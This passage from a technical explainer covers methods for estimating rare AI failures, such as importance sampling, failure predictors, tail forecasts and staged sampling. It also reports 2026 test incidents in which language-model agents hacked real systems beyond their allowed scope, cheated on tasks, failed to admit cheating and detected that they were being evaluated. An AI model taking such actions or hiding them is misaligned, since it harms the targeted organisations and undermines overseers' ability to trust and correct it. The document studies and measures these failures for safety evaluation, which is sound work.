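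KL doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the reference is a trusted policy that takes a harmless alternative 5% of the time, as Agent D does, and a catastrophic action once in a billion steps. Agent D's KL is practically zero and Agent E's is about 0.0507 nats per step. This ranks the agents correctly, but nearly all of Agent E's distance comes from taking the harmless alternative less often than the trusted policy does. If its departures were all harmless, its KL would still be about 0.0506. The likelihood ratio of the catastrophic action is 10,000, which the engineer would easily notice, but only if they knew to check that action.

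The engineer needs to weight each departure by the extra danger it creates, and Wagener and colleagues' advantage does this. Their proof uses an identity in which the agent's discounted chance of disaster equals the backup policy's chance plus the agent's average advantage divided by 1 − γ. If the overseer were the backup policy, Agent D's departures would add nothing to this chance, and Agent E's would add the full danger of its catastrophic actions. But the engineer would need accurate estimates of that danger, which have to come from past catastrophes, a model of the world or a person's judgment.

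The measures therefore have different requirements and blind spots.

| Measure | What it needs | How noisy it is | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of catastrophes | An overseer or program that recognises each catastrophe | Very noisy when catastrophes are rare | Dangers that haven't caused an event yet, and harms the overseer doesn't recognise |
| Threshold-based measures, such as average cost against a limit | A cost for each unsafe step, and a limit | Fairly precise for common violations, as noisy as a count for rare ones | Rare disasters that fit within the limit, and harms with no cost |
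| Deviation from the overseer's choices | Her choice at each step, or a good prediction of it | Precise when departures are common | Whether a departure does harm, and mistakes she would make too |
| Deviation from a trusted policy | Both policies' probabilities for each action | Little noise at a single step, more over whole episodes | With KL, large increases in rare disasters, and with an imitation, its errors about the person |
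| Deviation in return | A reward, plus a baseline or many episodes | Very noisy if rare disasters cause most of the losses | Any harm that the reward leaves out |
| Criticality | A simulator that can replay a moment, or a cheap proxy | As precise as the number of replays allows, but the proxy is poor | Danger that comes from the agent's own policy |

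## Can a catastrophe rate be estimated without waiting for catastrophes?

Random testing of a safe agent may take millions of trials to produce one catastrophe. An engineer who controls the test conditions, as in a simulator, can instead test the agent mostly where it is likely to fail and correct the estimated rate for that choice, or extrapolate from graded signs of risk that appear long before any catastrophe. Either method can reduce the testing a hundredfold or more, but either can also produce an estimate that looks precise and is much too low.

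### Testing where the failures are

Suppose a delivery robot has accidents only on icy pavements. Ice affects 1% of its trips, and the robot has an accident on 1% of those, so its overall rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or one accident in 10,000 trips. A million random trips would produce about 100 accidents, enough to estimate the rate with a typical error of 10%. If every trip were on ice, 10,000 trips would also produce about 100 accidents. An engineer could then multiply the 1% accident rate on ice by the 1% of trips that are icy, and so estimate the overall rate with the same typical error from a hundredth of the trips.

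This is *importance sampling*. Let p(x) be how often situation x normally arises and q(x) how often the engineer tests it. Each trial gets a weight w = p(x) / q(x), and the estimated rate is

(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / n,

where c is 1 if the trial ended in failure and 0 if it didn't. The engineer tests icy trips 100 times as often as they normally occur, so each accident has a weight of 0.01, and 100 × 0.01 / 10,000 = 0.0001.

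The formula is correct on average only if the engineer sometimes tests every kind of situation in which the robot can fail. Suppose the true rate is still 0.0001, but a tenth of the accidents happen on steep kerbs, which nobody suspected. Ice then accounts for only 0.00009, and icy tests will give that estimate on average, however many she runs. After a million of them, the typical error is about 1%, so she would report 0.00009 give or take 0.000001. The true rate would be ten typical errors away, because the error bar covers only chance variation among icy trips.

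An error of a tenth hardly matters, but the icy tests can't rule out a much larger one. If nine-tenths of the accidents happened on kerbs, the estimate would be ten times too low and its error bar would still be small.

Mixing in some ordinary trips makes the estimate correct on average, but about 95% of experiments still give a figure that is too low. Suppose half of the 10,000 trips are ordinary ones. If a tenth of accidents happen on kerbs, the robot has a kerb accident once in 100,000 ordinary trips, so there is about a 5% chance of one in the 5,000. Without one, the estimate is still about 0.00009. A kerb accident has a weight of 2, because the engineer is testing kerbs half as often as they normally arise, so one raises the estimate to about 0.00029. Over many such experiments, the estimates average out to the true rate of 0.0001.

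To show that accidents away from ice are rarer than one in 100,000 trips, the engineer would need about 300,000 accident-free trips there by the rule of three, 30 times as many as she ran on ice. Importance sampling saves trips only if she already has good reason to think she knows where the failures are.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Evaluators usually don't know which situations make a learning agent fail, and failures may be too rare to reveal them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind studied this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). One of their agents controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Another 300,000 episodes would have produced about three falls, far too few to learn which starting poses are dangerous.

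Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often, and the training records included those falls. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network, the *failure predictor*, on these records, leaving out the start of training, when the agent failed constantly. The network takes as input the starting situation, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training program was adding to the agent's actions. It outputs f(x), the estimated probability that the agent fails from situation x.

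They also worked out how best to use such a predictor. The variance of an importance sampling estimate depends on the sum of p(x)²f(x) / q(x) over all situations, which is smallest when

q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x).

If the humanoid falls from one pose 1% of the time and from another 0.01% of the time, the engineer should test the riskier pose 10 times as often, relative to how often each pose arises. The factor is the square root of the 100-fold difference in risk because the same pose can lead to different outcomes. If the pose fully determined the outcome, the probability of a fall, f, would be either 0 or 1, and she would test only the poses that lead to a fall, in proportion to how often they arise.

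The program draws an ordinary situation at random, uses the predictor to compute f, and runs the agent from that situation with probability √f. Each failure counts as 1/√f. The program averages the results over all runs, then multiplies by the mean of √f over a large number of ordinary situations. Running the predictor takes almost no compute compared with running the agent, so the program can discard most of the situations it draws.

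The predictor f only has to get the relative danger of different situations right. If every value of f were 100 times too high, which is likely when the data come from weaker agents, the program would still choose the same mixture of situations, and the error would cancel in the final multiplication.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall. The car's starting situation was the shape of the track. They compared two tasks. In the first, the program looked for a single failure by drawing thousands of situations and trying the one with the highest f. In the second, it had to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time.

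| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor cut the number of episodes needed to find a failure by factors of about 200 and 3,100 (medians over five agents), but cut the number needed to estimate the rate by factors of only 14 and 34. The second reduction is smaller because estimating the rate requires sampling all the kinds of failure in the right proportions, not just finding one. Uesato and colleagues confirmed the estimates by also running 5 million random episodes of driving and 20 million of the humanoid. An engineer who needs the method because random testing is impractical could not check the estimates this way.

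They also used the estimates to choose between 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the 50, so it could not rank those 36. If the 500,000 test episodes were shared equally, each version had 10,000, and a version that falls once every 3,300 episodes on average could still complete 10,000 without falling. Testing with the predictor quickly exposed the weak versions and selected one that was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing selected. The choice mattered because reliability did not improve steadily during training, and the final version was not the safest.

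Predicting failures from weaker agents' records assumes that the finished agent fails in the same situations. That is reasonable for an agent gradually learning to balance, but not for one that finds a new way to fail. In Road Runner, the agent found the top corner of the screen only after 16 million frames. A predictor trained on earlier play would have had no deaths there to learn from and would probably have directed few tests there. Uesato and colleagues reduce this risk by designing the humanoid's predictor to give higher failure probabilities to situations unlike any in its records. They also suggest running random tests in parallel, so that the method never needs more than twice as many tests as random testing alone. This limits the number of tests, but random tests that find no failures can't reveal a gap in the predictor.

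### Training records from an overseen agent

When an overseer blocks catastrophes, the records contain fewer of the failures that the predictor needs. Suppose the agent attempts a catastrophe in 2,000 of 200,000 training episodes and the overseer misses 2% of those attempts. The records then contain 40 failures and 1,960 episodes in which the agent attempted a catastrophe but none occurred.

A predictor trained on these labels would learn where the overseer misses catastrophes. The engineer needs this to estimate the rate for the agent and overseer together, although 40 examples may be too few. The labels would mislead her about how the agent would behave alone, because they mark most of the dangerous situations as safe.

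To test the agent alone, the engineer could use the overseer's decisions to label each episode by whether it contained an attempt. False alarms would do limited harm, sending some tests to situations where the agent doesn't fail and adding nothing to the estimate. Dangers the overseer doesn't recognise are worse, since the predictor would learn to rate those situations as safe and the program would rarely test them. A Blocker trained on the same decisions would probably miss the same dangers, so the test would be weakest where the agent most needs testing. The engineer could partly avoid this by having someone other than the overseer review a random sample of episodes.

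The final test must run without the overseer, so it needs a simulator or another setting where failures do no harm. Importance sampling reduces the number of trials, but some of them must still end in failure. The humanoid experiments worked because the falls were simulated and harmed nobody.

### Failures that build up over many steps

Choosing the starting situation helps little if the accident depends on what happens later. A robot may start safely and then be hit by several gusts of wind from the same direction. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, therefore chose the disturbances at every step. They tested this on a controller that balances an upright pendulum for 20 steps while random forces push it. The controller failed about once in 50,000 attempts.

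The difficulty is that the weight of a whole sequence is the product of the weights at each step,

w = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … × (p₂₀/q₂₀),

where p₁ is the normal probability of the first disturbance, q₁ is its probability in the test, and so on. If the test makes every push in a fatal sequence twice as likely, the whole sequence becomes about a million times as likely and its weight is one-millionth. But if another fatal sequence becomes half as likely at each step, its weight is about a million. A program that happens to sample this sequence will produce an absurdly high estimate, and one that doesn't will produce an estimate that is too low.

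Corso and colleagues trained a second program, the *proposal*, to push the pendulum over in ways that were as natural as possible. Real failures are too rare to learn from at first, so training starts by counting the worst attempts, a fixed share of the total, as failures. As the proposal learns to imitate them, its attempts get worse, and the threshold for failure becomes stricter until only real failures count.

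Because a pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, the researchers trained one, two or four proposals at once so that each could specialise. The table shows the results for pushes of any strength, with 50,000 simulated attempts per estimate and ten repeats. An average error of 1.0 means the estimate was typically off by as much as the true rate itself.

| Method | Average error | Average bias |
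|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.03 | +0.43 |
| One proposal | 0.51 | −0.51 |
| Two proposals | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Four proposals | 0.14 | +0.02 |

Random testing does badly because only about one in 50,000 attempts fails. One proposal gave a more worrying result: its estimates were about half the true rate in every repeat, as would happen if it found only the falls to one side. The estimates varied by only about 2 percentage points, so an engineer who ran the method ten times to check it would have seen nearly identical answers and no sign of the error.

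With two proposals, one learned to push the pendulum left and the other right, and the bias nearly disappeared. Corso and colleagues could choose a sensible number of proposals because it is known how a pendulum falls, but the number of ways a car can crash is unknown. They also tried adding ordinary random attempts, as in the example of the kerbs, but these never produced a failure and so contributed nothing.

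The pendulum is a very simple system, and early experiments with many disturbances at each step failed. The method also needs a realistic probability for each disturbance. A driving test, for example, needs a model of how pedestrians move and how sensors go wrong, usually based on expert knowledge. If pedestrians step into the road more often than the model assumes, the estimated crash rate will be wrong even if the sampling works well.

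### Extrapolating from graded risks

Importance sampling still requires some failures to occur. Another approach is to measure how close the system comes to failing and extrapolate the trend. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) applies this to language models, which a developer may test on a few thousand questions before releasing them to users who ask billions.

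A language model's answers are partly random, so it may refuse a dangerous question 9,999 times and answer it once. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a question produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. This graded measure can be informative even when every answer so far has been safe. It varies greatly between questions, and most of the risk often comes from the few where it is highest. The developer therefore needs to know the highest value among far more questions than she can test.

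The forecast relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution takes one of three standard shapes whatever the rest of it looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. If the tail is Gumbel, then for large n the score that one question in n exceeds satisfies

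ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where a and b are constants. This is a straight line. They fit it to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

In a simplified example with two points, suppose one test question in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.001. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −9.21 and −6.91, so going from one question in 100 to one in 1,000 shrinks the logarithm by a quarter. A straight line in ψ means that each further tenfold increase in rarity again shrinks it by a quarter.

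| Questions asked | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | forecast |
| 1 million | 0.05 | forecast |

Small risks add up over many questions, as they do over many training steps, so at least one harmful answer can become likely even if no single question is very risky.

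To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 others. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. Low forecasts are the worse error for a developer because they make an unsafe model look safe.

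However, the average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the forecasts were fairly good and some were useless, and the method doesn't yet give a margin of error that a developer could use to tell a good forecast from a useless one.

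Most of these tests also used a substitute for harm, the probability that the model writes one particular sentence, which can be calculated in a single step. But a harmful answer can take many forms, so in a smaller test the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions and checked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts still worked fairly well, correctly predicting 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

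Jones and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions in which the model could choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. They varied the model's instructions and forecast how likely it would be to choose the bad option under instructions they had not yet tried. The average error was 0.05 overall, but 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where the model had not preferred the bad option under any instructions tested.

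The method assumes that future questions resemble the test questions, but people who want harmful answers will change their questions until something works. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in questions. Jones and colleagues expect them to extend further, but a forecast for billions of questions is hard to check. The most serious risk is a failure with a different cause from those seen in the test. If one user in 50,000 writes in a way that reliably defeats the model's training, a test of 1,000 questions will probably include none from such users, so its ten highest scores won't reflect that failure.

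An agent like the Pong player also gives each action a probability, so an engineer could try the same calculation on the probabilities of catastrophic actions. She would have to stop the learning first, because the Pong player's probability of a catastrophic action kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3 as it learned. A forecast made while that probability was small would have been far too low.

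### Sampling from a less safe copy

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling answers because it takes a lot of computation. For a question that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, an estimate with a typical error of 10% takes about a million answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of answers needed by using importance sampling. They make a copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sample answers from the copy, and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

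They first showed how much testing a single answer can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five open models that had been through safety training. Each model answered each request once by always picking its most probable next word, then 10,000 times by sampling words at random from its predicted probabilities. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 attempts |
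|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To make the less safe copy, the researchers compare the model's internal activity on examples that do and don't show the unwanted behaviour, take the average difference, and add a multiple of it to the activity while the model writes. If the multiple is too small, the copy gives few harmful answers, and if it is too large, the copy gives answers that the original would almost never write, which get tiny weights in the estimate. To keep the copy close to the original, they blend the two models' probabilities for each word, or let the copy write only the start of the answer and the original write the rest. A program chooses the settings by trying many combinations on a tenth of the requests.

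With 1,000 samples per request, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and it could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for estimating how often answers to harmless questions contained flattery or invented facts, and it saved the most samples where these were rarest.

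The agreement covers only the more frequent harms, because the comparison left out every request for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. Some of the estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is far too low for 10,000 samples to confirm. These estimates may be right, but a copy that misses some ways of giving a harmful answer would also produce very low estimates.

The estimates also depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewriting. A precise estimate for one wording therefore gives little idea of the risk from real users, who phrase the same request in many ways.

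They then used the risks measured on 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was a fairly easy test because they split the rewritings at random, so nearly every request in the 70% was a rewording of one they had already measured.

Angell and colleagues note that their method needs access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. They also note that the judge can be wrong, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might cause harm the judge doesn't detect. They tested the method only on single questions and on models that don't reason at length before answering, although they show how the formula would extend to conversations.

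### Training the copy to fail

Making the copy by Angell and colleagues' method requires examples of the bad behaviour, which may be unavailable if it is very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the copy to produce the event without having seen it. They show what a good copy needs by splitting the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true probability, into two parts:

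(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here N is the number of samples and r is the share of the copy's samples in which the event occurs. χ² measures how unevenly the copy raises the probabilities of the different ways the event can happen, and is zero if it raises them all by the same factor. On the icy pavements, r was 1% and χ² was zero, so with 10,000 trips the relative variance was 99/10,000, which is a typical error of about 10%. If the copy produced the event half the time and χ² was still zero, 100 samples would give the same precision.

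Raising r is fairly easy, but pushing hard for the event tends to make the copy produce it in one favourite way, which raises χ². Yang and colleagues therefore train the copy to maximise

S − λR,

where S rewards progress towards the event, R is a penalty based on the KL divergence between the copy and the original, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They adjust λ during training. When the weights of the copy's samples become very uneven, the program raises λ to pull the copy back towards the original, and when they are even it lowers λ.

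S doesn't have to match the event exactly. Suppose the event is that an AI agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. It may be hard to write a formula that rewards progress towards the whole sequence, but the agent can't delete the data without issuing a delete command, so S can reward that command. Some of the copy's samples will contain the command without the permissions, and these count as zero. Making S too narrow is much worse, because if it rewards only one of several ways to delete data, training will neglect the others and the estimate will be too low.

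To check their estimates against true probabilities, Yang and colleagues chose rare events such as a particular word fragment appearing somewhere in the output. The original model assigns a probability to that fragment at each position, and adding up these probabilities until the fragment appears gives an accurate reference value, even if the fragment almost never appears. The team tested more than 300 events on two small models, some with a probability of one in a billion. For events between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation needed to train the copy. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. An ordinary sample of that size would almost certainly contain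 no such events.

These results cover far lower probabilities than Angell and colleagues could check, but for much simpler events. None of the events is a real safety failure, the outputs were at most 50 tokens long, and S was designed to match the event closely. We don't yet know whether anyone can write a good S for a complicated kind of harm.

The checks during training also can't prove that the copy covers every way the event can happen. Yang and colleagues point out that the weights look uniform when all the samples come from the same few routes. In the test of icy pavements, every accident has a weight of 0.01, which is a perfect score for uniformity, but the kerb accidents are missing entirely.

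### Reaching a rare event in stages

Outsiders who test a commercial model can usually only send it questions and read the answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare behaviour under this restriction with a method called RareTrap, which breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones that are each easy to measure.

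They applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model, to find how often a random prompt makes it produce at least 20,000 tokens. Such runaway answers waste a lot of computing power. The program first sent 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens. It kept the prompts behind those answers and made small random changes to them, keeping only changed prompts whose answers were still at least that long. This gave a new set of 1,000 prompts, all with long answers, and the longest tenth of these passed 1,719 tokens. The next stage reached 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the prompts in the final set passed 20,000. The estimate is

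0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.0003.

The whole procedure used 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would contain about one such answer. RareTrap gives a better estimate and also collects hundreds of examples that developers can study.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones for runaway length, and also tested the open models for extreme repetition. On prompts from the same source, the open models' chance of a runaway answer ranged from 0.4% to 100%. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, the behaviour was common enough to measure with 200 random prompts.

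Eshra and colleagues describe these figures as controlled reference measures for comparing models. They aren't rates that users would experience, because the prompts are strings of 40 tokens that a program picks by their position in a smaller model's internal map of its vocabulary. Changing the smaller model can also change the result greatly. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimate was 55% with prompts based on its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts based on another model's. The alternative, simulating realistic conversations, gives more relevant rates but can't measure very rare behaviour precisely.

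They checked their estimates against random sampling in four cases, and the average of five runs agreed in each. They don't claim the method is accurate for probabilities much lower than those they checked. They also note that ties, such as several answers of identical length, can bias the estimate.

The method works only if some runs come closer to the harmful behaviour than others. An answer of 8,000 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000, but a robot that is about to run over a child may show no earlier sign that the program could use to rank its runs. When a learning agent has an overseer, an attempt is a natural intermediate stage, because a catastrophe happens only if the agent attempts it and the overseer fails to block it. In a simulator that can save its state, an engineer could store the moments just before each attempt, restart from them many times with random variations, and count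 how often the Blocker lets a catastrophe through. In Pong, this would avoid waiting about 100,000 frames for each new attempt by the trained agent. But the engineer has to recognise an attempt to store it, so the method would miss any kind of harm that neither she nor the Blocker recognises.

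## How are serious incidents counted in language-model agents today?

A *language-model agent* is a language model that takes actions as well as writing text, for example by running programs or using websites. In 2026, several of these agents broke into computer systems, or tried to, without permission, and the organisations involved published some counts. Most counts come from tests, in which evaluators often switch off an agent's safeguards to see what it can do. These test counts don't measure how often such incidents would happen in training or ordinary use, where the safeguards and tasks are different.

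### Nineteen actions in 122 test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found an incident of this kind in July 2026. It had given seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with the developers' misuse filters off and internet access so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts at the exercise, or runs. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and AISI listed 19 such actions.

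The rate is 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 4.0% to 14.6%. Treating the 19 actions as independent events would give 0.16 per run, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.24. That interval is narrower relative to the estimate, but the extra precision is false because, according to AISI, the 19 cases were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The number of actions also depends on how finely reviewers divide the forbidden plan an agent carries out.

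The ten runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. At the extreme, if all ten had a single cause, they would count as one event in 122 runs, and the upper end of the interval would be only 4.5%.

The overall rate also averages over large differences between models. AISI gives the number of runs for two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and subtracting these from the total gives the number for the rest.

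| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | Exact 95% interval | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% | 0 |

If all the runs were independent and the first two models were equally prone to this behaviour, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Some runs are linked, so the evidence is weaker than that.

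What the agents were allowed to do is also debatable. OpenAI says the instructions for these runs named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without breaking the rules. These runs belong in a separate row, since a task that seems impossible within the rules may push an agent to break them. However, AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs with correct instructions.

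AISI examined these runs because its security staff had noticed unusual data leaving a test system. A rate calculated from tests chosen because something went wrong will usually overstate the rate across all tests. AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed, which could raise or lower the overall rate.

AISI found no evidence that these attempts caused real-world harm, so a count of harms alone would have been zero. It says that several attempts came close to succeeding. In the most serious case, a volunteer or employee on an outside software project stopped the agent, and that person had never agreed to oversee a test.

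### Four rates for one model

Evaluators have published at least four different rates of rule-breaking for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the 2.9% above is the lowest. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports a broader AISI count from July, in which Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs. AISI defined "cheating" as taking any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal.

In September, AISI tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation that affected no live systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI counted the runs in which a model completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test. The fourth rate comes from OpenAI's own testing. The security company Socket quotes it in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in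 Testing*.

| Evaluator | What it counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July incident | Runs with unsanctioned action on the live internet | 2.9% | Mythos 5: 21% |
| AISI, September simulation | Runs with a completed attack outside the scope | 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2%; GPT-5.5: 0% |
| AISI, July study of cheating | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 12.6% | Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8% |
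| OpenAI | How often the model went beyond the authorised target | 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The last row ranks Sol and Astra in the opposite order from AISI's simulation. OpenAI also reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Both organisations could be right if an agent respects the limits of most tasks but breaks them in one particular kind of situation. AISI says that information from earlier incidents was valuable in its assessment, which suggests that it built its simulation around situations where agents had already misbehaved. The 29.2% would then apply only to those situations and, like the robot's accident rate on icy pavements, be much higher than the overall rate.

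Help Net Security gives the September percentages without the number of runs. If Astra and Sol had equal numbers, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 runs each, with 14 completed attacks for Astra and 3 for Sol. The exact confidence intervals would then be 17% to 44% for Astra and 1.3% to 17% for Sol, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, but if it also had 48 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 6%, so it might be no safer than Sol. AISI has released a tool that continues testing where estimates are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough, which should make zeros like this easier to interpret.

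The September rate also depends on how AISI treated borderline cases. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks. AISI considers the main weakness of the simulation to be that a model may behave differently if it notices that the environment isn't real.

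Incidents have to be counted from records of what the agents did, because the models' own accounts are unreliable. In the July study, models often failed to admit that they had cheated, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Success rates in hacking tests measure skill, not how often serious incidents happen. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed it in 11 of 11, excluding one run that an infrastructure problem cut short. AISI told the models to break in and disabled internet access. The figures have clear denominators, but 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. Because of a setup error, both models also started further inside the network than AISI intended.

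### Incidents without a denominator

Other disclosures from 2026 describe incidents without giving the number of runs that could have produced them. Help Net Security lists three such incidents. OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, and an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system. These incidents show little more than that the rate isn't zero. Three incidents in 1,000 runs would be alarming, but three in 100 million might reflect a rare fault in the test equipment.

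Anthropic later searched its records for more incidents like the four it already knew of. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Claude found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by one partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The useful denominator is the number of runs with that error, and the rate among those runs could be far higher than the one per 2.3 million found by dividing 4 by 9.2 million. That calculation is wrong because the 9.2 million are only the transcripts that the first scan flagged, not all the runs Anthropic searched, and most may have carried no risk of this kind.

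The search is also weak evidence that nothing else happened. A reviewer that misses half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time, and incidents that nobody has noticed may be harder to find.

Adding up the disclosures would not give a reliable total. OpenAI and AISI describe the same two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, so the total would include them twice. Anthropic's count of four does not include what Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests.

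### Simulating a release before it happens

Counting misbehaviour in real use avoids the artificial conditions of a test, but it can only be done after the model is public. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) estimate the rate of misbehaviour before release. They take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another language model, the grader, labels each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or deceiving the user about its use of tools. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast rate of that behaviour.

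After the release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model, so anyone with the data can check the forecast. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

The usual alternative is to test a new model on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. On such prompts, the share of unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% with GPT-5.2 to 2.9% with GPT-5.4, while in real use it fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies. The test rate for GPT-5.4 was therefore about 180 times the real one. The simulation forecast a rate of 15.9 for GPT-5.4, matching the real one. Few of its forecasts were this accurate, but it predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where a real rate changed by at least half, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

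A much simpler method is to forecast that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as many.

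To find the cause of such errors, researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates, so the gap between simulated and real rates shows how much error comes from the simulated environment and how much from using older conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its contribution, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

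The grader's mistakes don't show up in these comparisons. If it misses half of all harassment both before and after the release, the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are half the true rate. False alarms also inflate the measured rate of a rare behaviour, as they do with a Blocker.

Simulated deployment has an advantage over ordinary tests, which models can easily recognise. Williams and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether records of GPT-5.2's behaviour came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records in every category of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. *Metagaming*, which is reasoning about how the model is being overseen, appeared in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. These counts can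 be too low, because OpenAI measures metagaming only when it appears in a model's written reasoning.

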